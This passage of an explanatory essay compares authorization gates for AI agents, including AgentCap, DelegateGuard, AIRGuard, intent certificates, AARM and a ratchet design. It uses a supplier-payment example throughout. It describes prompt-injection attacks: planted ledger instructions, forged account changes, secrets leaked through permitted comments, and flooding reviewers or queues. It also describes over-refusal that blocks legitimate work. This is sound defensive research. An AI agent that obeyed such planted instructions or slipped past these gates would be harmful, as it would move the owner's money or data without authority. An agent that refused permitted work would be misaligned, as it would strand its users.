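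In AgentCap, a delegated token keeps its parent token's action and resource, and it cannot last longer or allow more calls than the parent. These limits apply to each token separately, so an agent with one payment left could create two helpers with one payment each. To enforce single-use authority, the gate must therefore count all their payments against a shared total.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on 45 attacked workflows with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. Data leaked in 38 workflows without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. The agents completed all 45 matching tasks that contained no attack. In a separate comparison, DelegateGuard blocked all ten attempts to act after cancellation or send the wrong kind of data, while a fixed list of allowed destinations blocked none.

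The protection depends heavily on the first grant in the chain. When the researchers added one external destination to that grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the gate worked as before.

### Leaks through a permitted destination

All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. The researchers prove that no gate of this kind can prevent such leaks, because it checks the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of delegation but ignores the content and volume of what the agent sends. Such a gate will permit some message carrying secret content to any authorized destination that outsiders can observe.

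The proof starts with a harmless comment that the gate permits. If a secret replaces the comment's text and everything else stays the same, the gate receives the same information, so it must permit this comment too. Anyone who can read the comment then learns the secret.

The proof assumes that the secret can have the same data label as the harmless text. If trusted code labeled every piece of data and preserved the labels, the gate could keep a customer list out of a code comment. It still could not stop the agent from revealing too much about a software flaw that the comment was supposed to discuss.

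The proposition may not apply to a gate that inspects content, but such a gate can block legitimate work. In one test, a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all the leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. An exact grant can also avoid the problem, because its hash covers the text of the comment and the agent can post only the text that somebody approved. This prevents a leak only if that person reads the text properly. The note to the supplier in the Northwind payment needs the same careful reading, since it leaves the company and a compromised agent could hide data in it.

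### What OAuth supplies

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another through a token. Two extensions supply parts of a grant that covers a single action.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program trades one token for another. With impersonation, the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk. With delegation, the new token can identify both, so a log can record that the agent acted for the clerk. Each deployment must decide what the tokens mean and how to secure them. The new token can carry fewer permissions than the original, but the standard does not guarantee this, and revoking the original generally does not revoke the new one.

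*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets a program request permission for a specific payment rather than general access to payments. One example request specifies a transfer of €123.50, the payee and the receiving account. A request for the Northwind payment could likewise specify €4,800 and the full number of the account ending 2046.

This standard has no general way to determine whether one request exceeds another, because each service defines its own fields. For example, permission to write might include permission to read in one service but not in another. Software that enforces attenuation therefore needs comparison rules for each service. The standard's example token also lasts 3,600 seconds, long enough for an agent to submit the same payment twice, so the payment service must separately ensure that the payment runs only once.

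Two individual proposals address other gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents acting for people. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let programs look up what a service's authorization types require instead of relying on private arrangements. The company still has to decide what a clerk may delegate to an agent.

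### A grant for every act or a bounded grant

Issuing a grant for every act takes very little computing time. AgentCap took a median of about 67 microseconds to issue a token and 80 to verify it. Having a person approve each act is a larger burden, and approval fatigue makes each decision less reliable as the number of approvals grows.

For routine work, the controller could instead approve a bounded grant, such as one payment a month to Northwind's account ending 2046, of at most €5,000 each, for a year. The agent could pay at most €60,000 under this grant, all to Northwind. Fixing the account matters more here than fixing the amount, because a grant to pay exactly €4,800 to any account would risk less money but be far more useful to a thief.

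A company can also combine the two by having the controller approve the bounds once and the gate issue an exact, single-use grant for each payment within them. This still protects against changed arguments, outdated facts and repeated use, and the controller doesn't have to approve a payment every month. EBL-Core leaves bounded and multi-use grants to a future extension, but this arrangement would work without them if the policy accepted her standing approval as evidence. However, she would no longer review each payment, so she could not catch an odd one, such as an inflated bill below the limit.

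Whether that chance is worth paying for depends on quantities that a company could measure. Let *c* be the cost of one review and *p* the share of proposed payments that are bad. Let *m*₁ be the share of bad payments that get through when a person approves each one, *m*₂ the share that get through under a bounded grant, and *L* the average loss from a bad payment. Individual approval is worthwhile if

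*c* < *p* (*m*₂ − *m*₁) *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one payment in 1,000 is bad, individual approval stops an extra half of the bad ones, and the average loss is €4,800. Each review is then worth €2.40, enough for only a few minutes of a controller's time. A first payment to a new account could justify a much more expensive review, because it is probably more likely to be bad.

The tests of EBL-Core, AgentCap and DelegateGuard involved no human approvers, so they don't supply these figures. Researchers could give accounts staff the same stream of simulated payments, some of them fraudulent, and randomly assign each person to approve every payment or to set bounds. They should vary the number of payments per day, since *m*₁ probably rises with the workload. They would record the money lost, the staff time used, the legitimate payments delayed, and how often a grant lapsed before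 the agent could use it. They should also count the fraudulent payments that fell within the bounds people set. If there were few, bounded grants would be the better choice for routine payments; otherwise, the company would need narrower bounds or individual approval.

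## What to do when the sources disagree

A grant can tie the controller's approval to one exact payment, but it doesn't determine how much that approval should count if the supplier register contradicts it. The gate needs a fixed rule for combining all four sources into one decision.

### Three combining rules

The most permissive rule allows an action if any one source supports it, while the strictest requires all four to agree. A third rule uses one source to set limits and another to select an action within them. For example, policy determines which payments are allowed and what evidence each one needs, and the clerk requests one of them.

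Let *R*, *P*, *S* and *A* be the sets of actions that the request, policy, the records and an approver support, and let *N* be the actions for which policy requires no approver. The gate then allows the following:

- Any one suffices: *R* ∪ *P* ∪ *S* ∪ *A*
- All must agree: *R* ∩ *P* ∩ *S* ∩ *A*
- Policy sets limits: *P* ∩ *R* ∩ *S* ∩ (*A* ∪ *N*)

The last two differ only in *N*. When policy doesn't require an approver, the limiting rule doesn't require one either. The table applies the rules to several payments the agent might propose. The policy column covers only the supplier and the amount, and the register column covers the account.

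| Proposed payment | Request | Policy | Register | Approver | Any one suffices | All must agree | Policy sets limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October, €4,800 to 7731 | Yes | Yes | No | Not asked | Pays | Blocks | Blocks |
| The same, after the controller approves it from the agent's summary | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Pays | Blocks | Blocks |
| October, €4,800 to 2046 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not asked | Pays | Waits for approval | Pays |
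| October, €5,200 to 2046 | Yes | Only with approval | Yes | Not asked | Pays | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| November, €4,800 to 2046 | No | Yes | Yes | Not asked | Pays | Blocks | Blocks |

Under the permissive rule, the agent pays in every row. The strict and limiting rules differ only on the correct October payment, which the strict rule delays. That delay can be worthwhile. If a forged letter had already changed the register to 7731, the first row would have no "No" entries, and the agent would pay the thief under the limiting rule. Under the strict rule, it would refer the payment to the controller, who might phone Northwind.

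### Why one source is too few

The best argument for letting any one source authorize an action is that sources go out of date. If Northwind really has changed banks and the controller has confirmed it by telephone, the register is wrong, and it seems perverse to follow it instead of her.

An attacker then needs to get past only the weakest source. The forger can't edit company policy, but he may well persuade a controller who reads only the agent's summary. Every additional source gives him another chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that his chances of getting past each of the four sources are 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. He succeeds 20% of the time if he tries only the weakest, and about 32% of the time if he can try all four and they fail independently.

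A system can end up with this rule without anyone choosing it. Progent's published procedure, for example, allows an action if either a company rule or the task's policy permits it.

If the change of bank is real, the controller can instead enter the new account in the register through the usual confirmation procedure, and the gate then repeats its comparison. Her knowledge still determines the outcome, but through a corrected record that the gate can also use for the next payment.

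### Why four agreeing sources block good work

Requiring every check to agree blocks more good actions than relying on one. Suppose each of four checks wrongly blocks 2% of good actions, and their mistakes are independent. A good action passes all four with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, so together they block about 7.8%. In a company that makes 500 legitimate payments a month, that is about 39 blocked payments, compared with 10 for a single check.

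Real checks are not independent, because several of them are likely to block the same unusual but legitimate payment, such as a first payment to a new supplier. The total would stay at 2% if all four always blocked the same good payments and reach 8% if they never blocked the same one, so 7.8% is close to the worst case.

But checks provide less security when they make the same mistakes. If each of the four checks independently missed 10% of fraudulent payments, only one in 10,000 would get past them all, but if they all missed the same payments, 10% would. One forged letter can mislead the register, the clerk and a careless approver. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers and the classifier both allowed 110 of the 1,053 commands, slightly more than the 100 or so expected if their errors were independent. A company that adds a fourth check should therefore ask whether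 that check uses different information from the other three.

### Inferred intent that can only narrow

The limiting rule is easy to state when a clerk names a supplier and a month, but harder to apply when a model has to infer what the user wants, because the model may be wrong. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to use such an inference without trusting it. Before the agent starts work, a gateway turns the user's message into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action requested, the objects they may affect, how large the effect may be and how confident the system is in its interpretation. Attachments and web pages cannot supply any of this information.

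The certificate works inside a fixed policy that the owner has already set. If *P*(*a*) is the policy for application *a*, and *P*(*u*) is the policy for the session derived from request *u*, then

*P*(*u*) ⪯ *P*(*a*),

where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The gateway first hides tools that the request doesn't need. For instance, an agent asked to summarize recent records never learns that it has a tool for exporting them in bulk. The gateway then compares each proposed call with the certificate. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50 and the agent proposes 2,350, the call fails even though the tool is the right one.

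The certificate for the clerk's request would permit one payment to Northwind Printing for October. It could not permit a payment to an unregistered supplier, however the model interpreted the request. EBL-Core applies the same principle to the rules a department adds to the company's root policy.

Confidence determines how far a permitted action may go, but even complete confidence can't expand what the fixed policy allows. If confidence is low, the gateway asks the user to clarify and never falls back on the application's full permissions. Medium confidence leads to a draft or preview for someone to review. The action runs immediately only if confidence is high and the risk is low.

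Zhu and Wang claim that the session never exceeds the owner's policy, however bad the certificate is, as long as every call passes through the gateway. They say that keeping it within the user's request also depends on an accurate certificate and on the gateway correctly predicting what each call will do. A certificate for "payments to suppliers", for example, would comply with company policy but would let the agent pay the November invoice.

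The tests suggest that this second condition is harder to meet. Three open-weight models wrote certificates for 55 invented requests. They identified the kind of action correctly for 73% to 85% of the requests, but the exact objects for only 18% to 58%. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended immediate execution for 86% of the high-risk requests, though the gateway's rules would have overridden those recommendations.

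In a larger test, the same models both wrote the certificates and proposed the actions. Across 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts but executed no unsafe action. In 24 of the 40, the agent had increased an amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too loose to catch it. The other 16 involved misleading tool descriptions.

The system recorded no unsafe actions, but it also completed none of the 108 trials with ordinary requests without further review. It produced a reviewable draft in 36 of them. A gate that completes nothing also does no harm, so the result is little evidence that the system can tell good actions from bad. The main obstacle was malformed calls, which the models wrote in 67 of the 108 trials, rather than the limiting rule. A test with stronger models could separate the effect of the rule from that of the malformed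 calls.

Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded trials with stricter limits on amounts and objects. Unsafe drafts fell to zero, but useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. Narrowing is therefore safe for the owner, but the user loses useful drafts when the model sets the limits badly.

### Risk estimates that cannot create authority

AIRGuard, the gate that Qin and colleagues built around the idea of authority confusion, applies the same restriction to estimates of risk. It first describes every tool call in a common form that gives the capability used, the target, the expected effect, and the document or other resource that most directly led the agent to propose the call. It then compares this description with a record of current authority, which lists who issued it, to whom, for which targets and capabilities, and for how long. The record is invalid if the issuer is a web page or a tool's output.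 Authority for a single step can be narrower than authority for the task but never wider.

For a sensitive action, AIRGuard also estimates the risk as low, ambiguous or high, based on whether the task needs the action's effect and whether the action resembles a known attack. The gate then allows the action, logs it, asks the user, inspects it, runs it in isolation, quarantines it or blocks it. A high estimate can stop an action even if the authority record covers it, but a low estimate cannot release an action outside the record.

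Northwind needs both halves of the rule. If the authority record's only conditions are a registered supplier and a €5,000 limit, it covers the payment to 7731. A risk estimate could still stop that payment because the account number came from an email that anyone could have sent. If the agent proposes €5,200, the risk estimate may correctly be low, but the payment still has to wait for a second approver.

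The arrangement makes mistakes in the risk model less dangerous. An attacker who makes a payment look routine can still gain everything the authority record allows, but nothing beyond it. Qin and colleagues examined the attacks that still succeeded with two OpenAI models, and the largest group consisted of actions whose danger AIRGuard had failed to recognize. The paper is also inconsistent about uncovered actions. It says that AIRGuard never treats them as a matter for routine logging, but elsewhere it includes logging among the possible responses. An implementation that logged uncovered actions and ran them would break the rule.

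Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, which also includes 50 harmless tasks, and on DTAP-150, which has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance, law and programming:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
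| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22.0% | 4.0% | 86.0% | 75.0% |

The protection had little downside on AgentTrap, but on DTAP-150 Haiku completed 38 of the 50 harmless tasks (76%) instead of 47 (94%). Two competing defences did worse, with 52.0% and 42.0% of the harmless tasks completed, but they let through slightly fewer attacks (4.0% and 5.0%).

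AIRGuard stopped some attacks by disrupting the agent's legitimate work as well. In one AgentTrap case, a helper script would have inserted a hidden note into a presentation. AIRGuard blocked all execution, which prevented both the note and the presentation from being produced. In another, AIRGuard blocked access to a list of vendors and then let the agent read seven related documents. The agent never produced the misleading ranking that the attacker wanted, apparently because the first block had disrupted its work. Both cases count as successful defenses in the attack success rate.

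The experiment with GPT-5.4-mini also tested putting the gate's policy in the agent's prompt instead of using the gate. The prompt alone reduced attack success only from 22% to 17%, while the full gate reduced it to 4%. The prompt did not lower the task completion rate, but the gate lowered it by 11 percentage points. Much of what a company gains in exchange for that loss is the ability to stop an agent that disregards the policy.

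### Letting the request lift a denial

Some designers think a rule that only narrows what an agent may do is too rigid. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) specifies how a gate for agents should work, but does not build one. The gate would always block forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database. It would deny other actions by default, but could allow them if the context showed that they matched the user's intent. For example, if a user asked an agent to "clean up my test data" and the agent tried to delete database records the user owned, the gate would either allow the deletion or ask a person first, depending on its confidence.

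This can be compatible with the limiting rule. If the owner writes "users may delete their own test records when they ask to", the request satisfies a condition that the owner has set, and trusted code can check who owns the records. It becomes dangerous when the gate's estimate of intent does the work instead. AARM suggests measuring how far an action has drifted from the request by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and comparing them:

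*d* = 1 − cosine(embed(request), embed(action)).

The payments to 7731 and 2046 would probably score nearly the same, because their descriptions differ by only a few digits. Such a score might be useful for flagging an agent that has strayed from its task, but it is a poor reason to lift a denial, particularly because nobody can confirm what the user privately intended.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, offers a slower way to fix rules that are too strict. The system records denials that coincide with failed work and proposes a wider permission to the policy's owner. If the owner approves, the change applies only to later tasks. The owner has to look at more than the number of denials, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. The user loses some time on the current task, but no agent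 can gain wider authority by persuasion while the task is running.

### Payments that are harmless one at a time

All three combining rules can fail if the gate checks each action separately. Suppose the company ordered €9,600 of printing from Northwind, two invoices arrive for €4,800 each, and the clerk asks the agent to pay both. Each payment matches the request and goes to the registered account. Each is also below €5,000, so neither needs the second approver that a single €9,600 payment would have required. Even the strict rule would allow both payments if an approver looked at each one separately.

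In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) attributes this kind of failure to policy engines that decide each request independently. An agent that has read confidential material may need to lose its right to send messages outside the company, even if it is normally allowed to send them. AIRGuard keeps a running record for this purpose and responds more strictly to patterns such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

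Silverlock's model turns the history into a limit. When a task starts, the system intersects an approved template for that kind of task with the authority of the person and service that started it, and then applies the policies of whoever owns the data. The result, *C*₀, is the most the task can ever do. As the agent touches protected resources, its remaining rights can shrink but never grow:

*C*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ₙ.

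Silverlock calls the mechanism the Trust Ratchet. In its worked example, a finance team's agent downloads a settlement report from a payment processor each night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. At the start, the agent may also open support cases with the processor. Before the gate gives the model the downloaded report, it removes the agent's access to the processor and to support, and waits for every enforcement point to confirm the change. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this and the gate refuses, although it would have allowed the same action a minute earlier.

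The gate removes the rights before it releases the report, because otherwise a fast agent could send the data out before losing them. A person cannot restore the rights during the task. Work that needs them has to start again as a newly authorized task, and protected data moved to the new task keeps its restrictions.

The ratchet is mainly meant to stop data leaks, but it can also limit payments. After the first Northwind payment, the gate could lower the amount the agent may pay on that order without a second approver from €5,000 to €200. The second payment of €4,800 would then have to wait for that approver. This works only if the gate tracks the total per order rather than per task. Each new task resets the agent's rights, so if a clerk requested the second payment the next morning, a per-task limit would be back at €5,000. The gate should read the amount already paid from the purchasing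 system, where it is part of verified state.

Silverlock reports no measurements and concedes that a broadly drawn ratchet will block harmless work as well as harmful work. For example, an agent that legitimately needs to ask the processor about an odd figure in the report can no longer do so. Companies would have to choose the triggering events carefully and would still miss combinations nobody had thought of.

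### Refusing, changing, waiting or asking

Blocking an action is only one possible response to a disagreement. AARM requires a gate to support five decisions: allow, deny, modify, step up and defer. "Step up" means sending the action to a person for approval. The specification is still developing, and a working group described on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* page is now responsible for it. For Northwind, the four decisions other than "allow" would work as follows:

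| Decision | When it fits | Northwind example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | A source with the right to forbid the action has done so | The agent proposes to pay an unregistered firm |
| Modify | Exactly one safe correction exists | The agent adds a bank's express fee that policy forbids, and the gate removes it |
| Defer | A necessary fact is missing or in dispute | The register's account has changed and nobody has confirmed it |
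| Step up | The facts are clear but a permission is missing | The invoice is for €5,200 |

Modification keeps the work moving and can also conceal a problem. The gate could replace 7731 with 2046 and pay €4,800 to the real Northwind. But a false account number suggests that the whole invoice may be forged, in which case the company might owe nothing. If the gate corrects the number, it should also report the mismatch to someone and check the corrected payment, because that payment is a new candidate action.

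Deferral and escalation both pause an action, but they need different remedies. If a payment is waiting for a confirmed account, trusted code may be able to fetch the missing fact, whereas a payment above the limit needs a decision from someone entitled to make it. Sending every uncertain case to the controller would waste her time on questions a lookup could answer. When it is unclear what the clerk wanted, the gate should ask the clerk, as Zhu and Wang's gateway does.

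Under AARM, the gate must defer an action if two policies of equal priority conflict or if a rule refers to information that the session does not yet contain. If nobody resolves the matter in time, the gate denies the action by default. Actions that depend on a deferred one wait with it, while unrelated actions should proceed, so an email telling Northwind that the money is on its way would wait, but a payment to the electricity company would not.

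The number of pending actions must have a limit, after which the gate denies new ones. This keeps the backlog manageable, but an attacker could fill the queue and stop legitimate work by planting text that leads the agent to propose many doubtful actions. Zhu and Wang describe a related attack on reviewers, in which a flood of plausible drafts wears them out until they approve a bad one. A company could reduce both problems by limiting how many pending actions any one document or task may cause.

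Tallam adds rollback, which reverses an action after it has taken effect. It suits a changed database field much better than a bank transfer.

### When a correct refusal strands the user

Bhatia and Neuman describe a case in which a refusal harms the user. A user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment and permits it to pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and to send only the documents that the application requires. The assistant pays the deposit, which takes the apartment off the market. The user forfeits the deposit if the application falls through. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor recognizes that this goes beyond the permission and ends the process. The user loses the deposit and the apartment, and receives a generic error message.

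The monitor's refusal followed the rule correctly, but a person in the same position could have argued with the agency, asked for a manager or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman object that designers count such a refusal as a success because they measure the decision and ignore what happens to the user.

Their remedy adapts Sagas, a database technique that divides a long process into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action that runs if a later step fails. They want to put each compensating action inside the capability token that authorizes its step. A token that lets an agent reserve part of the user's budget would also carry the authority and instructions to release it. Existing systems usually keep such instructions in the first agent's plan, which the letting agency's agent never receives.

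No compensating action can recover a forfeited deposit. When a refusal would cause this kind of loss, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to pause before ending the process and show the user what it has completed, what it has undone, what is pending and what can't be reversed. The user then chooses which loss to accept.

This is a good proposal for the rental, because both the money and the private data belong to the user. It would be wrong for Northwind, because the money belongs to the company. If a late payment would incur a penalty, the clerk should know about it but should not be able to waive the account check to avoid it. The user's choice has to stay within the limits that others have set.

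The proposal also gives a dishonest counterparty some leverage. A fraudulent agency could take a deposit before making its real demand, knowing that the user would then see a prompt about the money they were about to lose. It would be better to intervene before the deposit is paid. The assistant could ask which documents the agency will require, and the gate could compare the list with the user's permission. The agency might still change its demands later, but the user would know that they had changed.

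Bhatia and Neuman worry that if an agent can easily undo its mistakes, its developer may become careless and let it guess more often. This is a hypothesis, and they have not measured the effect. To discourage such guessing, they want each reversal to count against the agent's reputation. They also have no answer for a user who is asleep when the choice arises. If the agent refuses by default, that user loses the deposit, and if it proceeds by default, it sends out the bank history. The user would therefore have to state a preference in advance.

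### Evidence that would favour one rule

The published tests compare whole systems that differ in their models, policies and handling of refusals as well as in their rules for combining verdicts. A more informative experiment would check the same candidate actions against all four sources, record each verdict separately, and have experts label each action as right or wrong. Researchers could then use the same data to calculate the result of any combining rule. They would also learn how often the sources make the same mistake, which determines whether a fourth check is worth adding.

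With *p* and *L* again standing for the share of proposed actions that are bad and the average loss from one, let *d* be the share of bad actions that an extra check catches and the others miss. Let *f* be the share of good actions that the extra check alone blocks, and *K* the average cost of such a block. Requiring the extra check to agree is worthwhile if

*p* *d* *L* > (1 − *p*) *f* *K*.

With the earlier invented figures of one bad payment in 1,000 and an average loss of €4,800, a check that catches an extra fifth of the bad payments saves €0.96 per payment. If it alone blocks 2% of good payments, it pays for itself as long as *K*, the cost of clearing up a wrongly blocked payment, is less than about €48. A phone call might cost less than that, but a lost rental deposit would cost far more. Researchers who count refusals without measuring *K* therefore can't tell which rule is better.

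A low value of *d* would favour the limiting rule over universal agreement, since the extra approvals would catch little. A high value, especially in cases like the altered register, would favour universal agreement for those actions. To justify letting a request lift a denial, researchers would need to show that many denied actions were legitimate, that the gate could recognize them, and that attackers who knew the method could not imitate them. To justify the permissive rule, they would need to show that attackers could not find its weakest source, or that a delay does more harm than a successful attack, which is hard to imagine for payments.

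The stream should also contain sequences such as the two Northwind invoices, and experts should label each sequence as well as each payment. Otherwise a rule could score perfectly on single actions and still let an agent pay €9,600 without the second approver's approval.
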